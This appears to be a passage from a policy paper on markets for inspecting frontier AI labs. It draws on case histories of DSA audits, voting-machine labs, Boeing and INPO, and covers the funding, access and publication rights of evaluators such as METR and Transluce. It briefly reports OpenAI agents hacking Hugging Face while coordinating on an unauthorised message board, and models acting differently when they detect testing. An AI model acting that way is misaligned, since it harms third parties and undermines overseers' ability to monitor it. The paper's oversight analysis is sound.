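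Evaluators could also compete for assignments, with more labs going to whoever had the best record. But with five labs, reassigning one shifts a fifth of the market, which is a very large reward to base on a few uncertain test results.

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring each lab to buy liability insurance. The lab would still choose its insurer, which would assess the lab itself or hire an evaluator to do it. Insurers could compete on price, but one that underestimated the danger would lose money on claims. Weil concedes that this would not work for extreme catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for them, and so proposes keeping public oversight of those risks, which include biological weapons, the danger in Hadfield and Clark's example.

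## Case histories: industries where a few large firms must hire or house their inspectors

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough audit firms for an experiment. When only a handful of large companies need inspecting, there are too few to randomize, so most of the evidence comes from the histories of particular industries. European online platforms and US voting machine makers each hire private inspectors from a short list. Boeing employs its own inspectors, and the US nuclear industry shares a single reviewer.

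### Europe's largest online platforms

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on illegal content and other online harms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of these services must pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. The service picks the auditor, but the law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one client. The European Commission enforces the law and reaches its own findings.

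The first audits, published in late 2024, covered 19 services run by 13 organizations. Google ran five of the services, and Meta and Microsoft ran two each. Thirteen is close to the higher counts of frontier developers. Google and Meta are in both groups, and xAI bought X in 2025.

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). X hired FTI Consulting instead, and Wikipedia hired a smaller firm, Holistic AI. EY audited five of the eight social media services listed in the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

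The accounting firms had an advantage from the start. Many of them already had relationships with the platforms, as Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* points out. A rival accounting firm, Forvis Mazars, had warned the Commission that the new market might become as concentrated as financial auditing, and asked it to monitor the market.

These auditors don't have the financial problems of a specialist AI regulator, because their other business pays for most of their fixed costs and no platform's DSA fee could matter much to a firm with thousands of clients. If dependence on clients were the only source of leniency, they should have been willing to report failures, and they often were. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of both rounds of audits.

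| Result | First round (19 services) | Second round (23 services) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive overall opinion, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Negative findings, as a share of all findings on single obligations | 11% | 6% |

KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement, but its counts come from published reports.

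The overall opinions look harsher than they are because one negative finding makes the whole opinion negative. In the first round, auditors checked services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. A service facing 100 obligations, with an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one, would have only a 0.2 percent chance of passing them all (0.94^100). Google (2025) complained about this rule in its response to its second audit, in which EY found that its services met 94 percent of the audited obligations. Clients also have little reason to switch auditors when almost all of them fail, since the next auditor would probably fail them too.

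Auditors were more willing to fail platforms on concrete duties than on vague ones. In the second round, 43 percent of reports had a negative finding on the fairly concrete duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about the content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. The law also imposes a much vaguer duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to things like fundamental rights and public health. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that only X's auditor gave a negative opinion on that duty. The others mostly checked whether the right documents existed.

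A platform must assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. At least three auditors recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this, but none of the three said whether a particular launch should have triggered an assessment. Doing so would have required them to decide what counts as critical. The platforms therefore largely set the standard that their auditors applied.

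### What happened to the strict auditor

X's first auditor, FTI, found that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X had treated its policy of showing some borderline posts to fewer people, rather than removing them, purely as a safeguard. FTI thought the policy could also create risks, which X should have assessed as well.

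X declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission was still investigating the same duties and might interpret them differently. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a large accounting firm. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating. BDO followed that advice and made no negative findings on the duties it did judge.

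Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second, so at least 14 of the 16 services with a negative overall opinion kept the auditor that gave it. But X dropped the only auditor that had given a negative opinion on systemic risk. Albert acknowledges that changing auditors is legal and that some other EU rules require it, and X may have had other reasons. One dismissal isn't enough to show how often auditors lose clients for being strict, but every other auditor in this small market could see that it had happened.

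The industry group's advice also had an effect in the first round, when the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok withheld opinions on systemic risk. They said the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Albert thinks they also feared that a clear opinion might later conflict with the Commission's findings and expose them to legal claims. Reynolds and Francis thought the fear of lawsuits made accountants stricter with large clients, but here it seems to have led auditors to withhold opinions, which protects them from both the client and the government.

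By January 2026, 25 services had to buy audits, though Temu and XNXX had not published theirs by December 2025. The Commission had fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but its investigation into how X handled systemic risk was still open. Until the Commission says what adequate risk management looks like, it can hardly show that an auditor was too lenient. So d, the chance of catching a lax auditor in the honesty condition, is close to zero for vague duties such as managing systemic risk and much higher for concrete ones such as transparency.

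### The laboratories that test voting machines

The market for testing US voting machines is smaller, and its inspectors are specialists. Three manufacturers control nearly 90 percent of the election equipment market, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia voting overhaul could bring big payday to companies* (2026). They are Election Systems & Software (ES&S), Hart InterCivic and Liberty Vote, which took over Dominion in 2025.

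A manufacturer that wants federal certification for a voting system applies to the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and hires an EAC-accredited laboratory. The laboratory tests the system and writes a report, which the EAC's technical reviewers read before the agency decides. The standards are voluntary at the federal level, but many states require certification, so manufacturers have little choice but to buy the tests.

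Two voting-system laboratories are now accredited, Pro V&V and SLI Compliance. The EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) listed eight systems from six manufacturers in November 2026, with four at each laboratory. ES&S had submitted three of the eight, two to Pro V&V and one to SLI. ES&S therefore accounted for half of Pro V&V's federal list, so Pro V&V probably depends heavily on one client. SLI has more protection because it belongs to Gaming Laboratories International, which also tests gambling equipment.

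The market for testing voting systems used to have more sellers. For over a decade, a private association of state election directors accredited the laboratories. It stopped in July 2006, four months before a national election, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) had to set up a temporary replacement. The EAC invited the three laboratories that the association had approved, Ciber, SysTest and Wyle, to apply, and sent an assessor to each.

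Ciber was then the largest laboratory testing voting software, according to the digital rights group EFF, which described the old testing system as largely closed and funded by the manufacturers. The assessor found serious management and procedural problems at Ciber. According to the EAC's *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2007), Ciber had to develop standardized tests and a system for making sure that its staff performed every required test. The EAC also told it not to rely on test plans suggested by manufacturers. Ciber made changes, but in January 2007 some of its answers to the remaining problems still read "TBD".

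The EAC had never given Ciber the temporary accreditation, though people often describe this as a suspension. The agency published the names of the two laboratories that passed in August and September 2006. It did not explain what was wrong with Ciber until late January 2007, after Ciber had given the documents to New York's election board. In the November 2006 election, voters had used machines that Ciber had tested.

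Much of the disruption fell on New York. The state had signed a $3 million contract with Ciber in 2005 to test machines it was thinking of buying, according to Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing*, and it stopped the tests when it learned of the problems. Other states' machines could still be tested because SysTest and Wyle had passed. By November 2008, the EAC had added Ciber to its list of accredited laboratories.

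### A second laboratory drops out

SysTest took over New York's testing, and soon got into trouble too. EAC reviewers had repeatedly asked it for details of its tests. In October 2008, eight people from the EAC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which screens the laboratories, spent three days watching it work. Two letters in NIST's *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated* (2009) report that the testers appeared to be running some tests for the first time and changed the procedures as they went. Three test methods failed because of faulty procedures, mistakes or unfamiliar equipment. The visitors also pointed out possible machine problems that the testers had not reported.

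SysTest had moved some of its experienced testers to state certification work, which shows how few qualified people a small laboratory may have. A staff member had also led a manufacturer to believe that its equipment would pass. SysTest called this an isolated and unintended incident, and NIST later wrote that nobody had alleged a direct breach of ethics.

NIST suspended SysTest's accreditation on October 28, 2008, a week before the presidential election. The suspension did not affect voting machines already in use. NIST reinstated the accreditation four months later, after SysTest replaced some of its staff, documented its methods and trained its testers in ethics.

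The suspension disrupted SysTest's clients. Premier Election Solutions, formerly Diebold, sued SysTest, claiming that it had to hire another laboratory and that the suspension affected its relationships with election officials in 33 states. According to Courthouse News, the complaint also quotes a July 2008 EAC letter expressing concern that SysTest was "allowing and inviting manufacturers to play an inappropriate role" in developing test plans. SysTest replied that the EAC had taken its words out of context. New York's election board said it would have to consider stopping its tests for the second time in two years, according to re-mediaetc's *NY's Testing Lab's Accreditation Pulled* (2008), a campaigner's blog post.

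The federal agencies kept out the largest laboratory and suspended another within about two years, which is evidence that a government will sometimes remove an inspector even when there are only a few. It helped that four other laboratories, including Ciber, were accredited when SysTest lost its status, so manufacturers could go elsewhere. It also helped that federal staff read the test reports themselves, which is how they noticed that SysTest's were too thin.

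It would be harder to do the same today. By January 2019, the EAC listed only Pro V&V and SLI as accredited, and the accreditations of Ciber and another laboratory, iBeta, had expired. SLI is the successor to SysTest, the laboratory NIST suspended. For five weeks in late 2022, SLI was the only laboratory accredited to test to the EAC's latest standard, until Pro V&V also received accreditation (EAC 2022).

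Laboratories may have left because demand was small and irregular, although the lists don't include their reasons. States rarely replace their voting machines. Georgia's contract for 30,000 machines, for example, runs for ten years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, which would give their evaluators steadier work.

The EAC also limits shopping among laboratories by requiring a manufacturer to choose one laboratory for a system and stay with it. In 2007, the agency halted an application in which another manufacturer, Sequoia, named iBeta as its laboratory but SysTest and Wyle as subcontractors, according to Route Fifty's *EAC halts certification of e-voting system* (2007). ES&S can still compare laboratories over time by sending them different versions of its product.

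The EAC has had no commissioners since President Trump removed the last of them in July 2026. According to Just Security's *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*, staff can still certify machines under the existing standards but can't change those standards or hear appeals from manufacturers that lose certification. The commissioners voted on Pro V&V's accreditation in 2022, so the agency probably can't accredit a third laboratory until it has commissioners again.

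### Boeing's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees only one American maker of large passenger jets, Boeing. European authorities are the main regulators of its chief rival, Airbus. The FAA lets Boeing appoint some of its own employees to check designs and finished planes on the agency's behalf, instead of licensing inspection firms. Boeing pays and promotes these employees, who are known as authorized representatives. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit for this work had roughly 1,500 people, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

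The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight control software, called MCAS, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. The report blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee thought this made matters worse, because it meant that following the rules could not prevent two crashes in five months.

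One sign of pressure was that warnings stayed inside the company. According to AirInsight, an aviation news site, the committee documented several cases in which authorized representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA, and some in which a representative had raised concerns internally. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in one simulator session, its test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic.

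In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, about four in ten of the inspectors who responded had felt undue pressure, and nearly three in ten were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on the inspectors, according to Claims Journal (2020).

The committee found that FAA management had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). So a public regulator with one dominant client had trouble resisting it, even though Boeing could not hire a different regulator. When a regulator has no rival, the company loses the threat of switching (q in the honesty condition), but it can still lobby, control information and, for inspectors on its payroll, control careers.

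The pressure came partly from competition for sales. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee blamed Boeing for rushing the plane because it was competing with Airbus. Frontier labs also compete for customers, and a delay costs them money however a government organizes their inspectors.

Still, the arrangement can't be hopeless. Plane & Pilot notes that employees do certification work at nearly all aircraft manufacturers, and air travel became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on this practice. But inspection can also decline unnoticed while accidents are rare.

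### How the FAA took its authority back

The FAA couldn't realistically shut down Boeing, but it could take particular powers away from the company. In 2019, it took over the final check that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair in January 2024, the FAA also capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month.

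The FAA returned these powers gradually. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns at the final checks. In July 2026, the agency said that both were reaching similar findings and gave the whole job back to Boeing (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026). The monthly limit had risen to 47 by then. In November, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

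The alternating weeks resemble the repeat checks in Gujarat but are a weaker test. Engineers in Gujarat arrived without warning and measured the same chimney as the auditor. Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's checked different planes, and Boeing knew it had to do well to get its authority back. The checks also covered individual finished planes, whereas the MCAS failure happened when the FAA approved the design. Congress addressed design approval in a 2020 law that gave the FAA more say over who can act as authorized representatives and created penalties for managers who interfere with them.

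A government that licensed private AI regulators could copy the FAA's approach, taking back one task at a time instead of revoking a whole license. This would make the threat of punishment more believable when there are few regulators. But the FAA could do it only because it had inspectors who knew how to check planes. If a government without similar staff took over the testing of a frontier model, the testing would stop.

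### One reviewer for the nuclear industry

The US nuclear industry also lacks competing reviewers, but its reviewer belongs to the whole industry instead of one company. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member and pays dues. About twenty companies now run over 90 reactors.

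Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant and gives it a rating from 1 to 5. INPO shares the results with the industry's chief executives, so running a plant badly embarrasses a chief executive in front of the peers whose opinions matter most. INPO doesn't publish the reports, which makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes but prevents outsiders from judging how good the reviews are.

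In 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private reviewer, had criticized the plant's managers for years without much effect. After the shutdown, it took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. INPO had considerable influence, but mainly once the government had closed the plant.

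Several conditions support this arrangement. An accident at any plant could turn the public against every reactor, which is why Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's insurance. The industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's ratings in setting premiums, so a poor rating costs money.

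When nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they had little reason to hide their methods from one another. They could lend engineers to inspect other utilities' plants without losing customers. Reactors are also similar enough for reviewers to compare, and they produce useful data, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, long before a serious accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant that ignores INPO's advice.

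Even with all this help, INPO has missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. A disaster at one lab would probably bring harsher rules for all of them, and this shared risk is the best argument for the single industry body that some labs have proposed. But the labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and they would be very unlikely to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks examining an unreleased model. No mutual insurer bases their premiums on their safety, and no regulator like the NRC has the power and staff to shut one down. INPO also collects dues from about twenty companies, while a body for frontier AI would have about five.

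### The nearest match to frontier AI

These four cases can't be used to estimate how often inspection fails. Crashes and suspensions are documented far more thoroughly than years of competent inspection, so any collection of famous cases will make inspection look worse than it is. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having few clients. DSA auditors are giant firms applying vague new duties, while the voting laboratories are small and apply a detailed government standard. If one group is stricter, the reason could be the size of its firms or the rules they apply.

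Cases are more useful for testing claims that something always or never happens. SysTest's suspension shows that a government can punish an inspector even when there are only a few. The DSA auditors' caution shows that inspectors can avoid hard judgments even when they don't need the client's money. Boeing shows that a company can pressure its inspectors even when it can't switch to others.

The voting machine laboratories are the closest match for the market that private AI regulators would face. A few manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories, which need government accreditation and get much of their work from one or two clients. The market once supported more laboratories but now supports two, the same number as in the first break-even example. Competition did not prevent poor testing at Ciber or SysTest. Federal staff found the problems by visiting the laboratories and reading their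 reports.

But the voting laboratories only test whether a machine meets requirements that the government wrote, and a machine that miscounts ballots is clearly faulty. Hadfield and Clark's regulators would write the requirements themselves and decide whether a model was safe enough, often without a settled test. The DSA's systemic risk audits are a better guide to that kind of judgment, and they involve some of the same companies. A private regulator for frontier AI could have the finances of a small voting laboratory and the vague duties of a DSA auditor, a harder position than either has been in.

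## Observation: who evaluates frontier models today and who pays

No private regulator for frontier AI exists yet. The closest equivalents are a few evaluators that test the labs' models. Two of the best known, METR and Transluce, charge the labs nothing. Evaluators don't write requirements and can't stop a launch, so they are only a rough guide to how licensed regulators would behave. But they already do much of the technical work a regulator would need to do, and their budgets and agreements give some idea of what that work costs and how much it depends on the labs' cooperation.

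### Where the money comes from

METR studies whether the most advanced AI agents could escape their developers' control. The nonprofit lists among its donors several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. It also earns a little by advising the European AI Office. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at frontier labs. It does accept a lot of free tokens, the units of text that labs bill customers for. Its website lists 27 technical staff and six people in operations, besides its leaders and policy team.

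Transluce, another nonprofit, has a looser rule. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets it charge labs for evaluations if it discloses the payment, and sets no limit on the share of income that may come from labs or their staff. Transluce had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. According to the policy, 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. None came from the labs themselves.

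The 32 percent from Anthropic's staff alone is more than twice the 15 percent benchmark from accounting. The comparison isn't exact, because an employee who donates can't cancel a contract on the lab's behalf. But employees who own shares in a lab lose money if the public stops trusting it. A conflict can also arise when Transluce assesses a competitor of its donors' employer. Most of this money came from Anthropic's staff, and Transluce is about to assess OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The policy requires Transluce to disclose such connections when it publishes its findings.

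Goodfire, which develops tools for examining what happens inside a model, looks more like a supplier. It is one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The honesty condition covers a client that leaves or offers a reward, but not a lab rich enough to buy its evaluator. A government could block such a purchase with a condition in the license.

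Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher in addition to its tests. Customers outside the frontier labs would make Apollo less dependent on those labs, just as having many clients makes an accounting firm less dependent on any one of them.

Other evaluators cover particular dangers or come from other businesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm large enough that it would hardly depend on one lab's fees. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

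Governments have their own testers, but these rely partly on private evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute has used a METR dataset to check how reliably automated monitors detect problematic behavior, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) indicates that at least one government unit can run its tests on software METR has released. Sharing tools saves money, but officials who use the evaluators' methods to check the evaluators' work may repeat the same mistakes. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was about to get a new director in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

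### What an evaluation costs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on a message board that nobody had authorized. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside inquiry that followed. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying what the agents did and how they reasoned about it. METR took no payment. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

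*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and ran on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. By comparison, paying three people a generous $3,000 a day each for six days would cost $54,000, although the analysis and writing probably took longer. OpenAI therefore provided the evidence, the premises and the main tool for an investigation of its own agents. METR kept control of its conclusions, but it could hardly have done the work without OpenAI's help.

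The credits cost OpenAI less than their list price. An earlier theft, in March 2026, shows the difference. Attackers stole a key to METR's account with a model developer and, over three weeks, used credits worth about $600,000 at commercial prices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR lost no money directly, because the developer had given it the credits. A lab with spare computing gives up little by donating credits, but an evaluator that lost the donation would have to pay full price, so free credits give the lab some influence at very little cost.

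Evaluators also need people to compare the models with. In late 2025, METR was running a study with about 40 software developers, who had completed around 300 tasks with and without AI. It was separately measuring how long a task AI can handle. Most of the tasks in that measure took human contractors eight hours or less, and models could already finish many of them, so METR had started building longer ones. Three contractors paid $100 an hour to attempt 50 eight-hour tasks each would cost $120,000. If the tasks took 40 hours, the total would be $600,000. By mid-2026, METR had found that agents could finish some software projects that would take experts weeks, so this cost will probably keep rising while human comparisons remain useful.

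Security tests can require buying software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would attack serious flaws that nobody has published. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the test would lose much of its value once they became public.

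An evaluator also has to protect the secrets it learns, and much of the cost of doing so is fixed. METR (2026) explains that its staff sort information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. METR treated the theft of its key and an attempt in May to access its internal data as near misses. METR (2026) reported in August that it had increased its security spending afterward.

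METR estimated in late 2025 that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total happens to equal the $15 million fixed cost in the earlier break-even example. But METR gave its estimate in an appeal to donors, and much of the money was for research that a licensed regulator might not do.

These sums are small for the labs. California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue. Fifteen million dollars is 3 percent of that, and the credits for the Hugging Face inquiry are 0.08 percent. The largest labs earn far more, so these sums are an even smaller share of their revenue.

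Donors can afford the staff more easily than the computing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million general-support grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than METR was seeking for its three areas of work for the year. But Coefficient Giving's July 2026 grant for Epoch AI's computing was $600,000, which at list price would pay for one and a half inquiries like the one at OpenAI.

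### What the labs let evaluators see and publish

Testing a finished model from outside has become less informative. Axios reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, and that they often share one connection that limits how much each can use it. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. In August 2026, Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who they infer the user is, and are more cautious with AI lab employees. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the user. Evaluators therefore want training records and examples of ordinary use, which only the lab has.

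Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, gives another reason to work inside the labs. He argues that a model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal tests, before outsiders could check a released version.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access." Both labs had also signed, or said they were acting under, a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Each lab chose its own evaluators. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November.

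| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past records |
| What the lab can redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

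METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. Amodei limited redactions to security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and ruled out hiding findings just because they are unfavorable. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

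OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, after screening for security problems and conflicts of interest, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, but it can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

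Apollo Research has similar rights to explain its limits, but it can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. Staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can approach the evaluators, but the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation goes far.

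This disappointed some safety researchers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might keep Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding.

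METR has more freedom in its assessment at OpenAI. It will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities, but it and OpenAI agree in advance on the run and the resources.

An evaluator that disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This is better than having no appeal, but the committee is part of the organization being assessed. The committee will get an unredacted copy of Transluce's report. OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication.

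Transluce's published terms don't specify who can end the pilot early. OpenAI may not need that power, since the pilot lasts only six weeks and OpenAI can decline to arrange another. The two organizations plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating the next round of access.

Embedding also lowers the evaluator's fixed costs, because the lab provides the secure devices, workspace and computing, so a smaller organization can do the job. But the evaluator can't take the equipment to another client, and loses the use of it when the lab ends the arrangement. Embedding might therefore support more evaluators while making each of them more dependent on its host. It could also affect how evaluators feel about the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar, told Krywko that sitting among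 a lab's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

### How far the evaluators compete

METR and Transluce don't charge for their assessments, so they can't compete on price and others will struggle to. A company that wanted to sell the same assessment for $2 million would have to persuade a lab to pay for something two respected nonprofits do for free. Donations help public oversight now, but they may slow the growth of the paid market that Hadfield and Clark have in mind. A law requiring labs to buy oversight from licensed bodies would change this only if the nonprofits stayed out of that market or started to charge.

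The evaluators mostly divide the work by subject. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it in the summer of 2026, and Apollo Research tested it for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Each assessor also has its own subject under the November agreements; for example, METR studies the big training run and Goodfire analyzes the model's internal workings.

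All four agreements, however, concern alignment and the monitoring of models. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards subversion, and METR will look for misbehavior in a training run. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's four assessors all work in one of those categories, so OpenAI could probably replace one of them with another.

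Evaluators can compete for access. Testers who share a single limited connection already do, since one group's experiments use up capacity another group needs. Evaluators with better methods, a better reputation or more careful security should get more access, but so might evaluators that labs find easy to work with. An outsider can't readily tell which of these qualities a lab is rewarding.

Evaluators have also cooperated to limit this problem through the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that publishes a standard, AEF-1, on independence, access and transparency. METR staff contributed to the standard, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every evaluator insisted on the same conditions, a lab couldn't get easier terms by choosing a different evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for the same reason, along with mandatory disclosure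 of financial ties.

### Whether there are enough qualified people

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can establish. At AAL-1, an evaluator examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the evaluator uses more private information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the whole company. At AAL-4, the highest level, the audit is continuous and can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they regarded AAL-1 as the best current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. They did not think anyone could yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

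The embedded arrangements seem to move toward AAL-2, and they need more people than a test of a finished model. METR has six people at Anthropic. Placing six at each of the five biggest US labs would take 30 people, which is more than METR's whole listed technical staff, who also do research. Audits also go out of date when a model changes, so Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring as well as periodic reviews. They list rapid growth in the number and capacity of auditors among the main requirements for their plan. Many of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that might do the extra work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though they are also the people most likely to notice a shortage.

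Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies by his own count, sets a more demanding standard. He told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise it can't audit that role's work. A small specialist can't meet this standard for a large lab, but a lead auditor with several subcontractors might.

METR's hiring has gone better than this would suggest. In June 2026 it credited "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for a series of new hires, including researchers from top PhD programs and an experienced chief operating officer. This is good evidence that a well-funded, well-known nonprofit can recruit, but weaker evidence that five or six licensed regulators could do so at once, since METR may attract people who wouldn't work for a less prominent firm or one that labs paid.

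Independence rules make it harder to recruit evaluators, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a lab. One economist, for example, moved from OpenAI to METR in 2025. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction, and OpenAI's protocol for its assessors also includes waiting periods.

### Whether a lab has dropped its evaluator

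There appears to be no public case of a lab dropping an evaluator over an unwelcome finding. In May 2026, METR published a review which found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed, and published both its original review and an updated one. Five months later, Anthropic nonetheless gave METR far more access than before.

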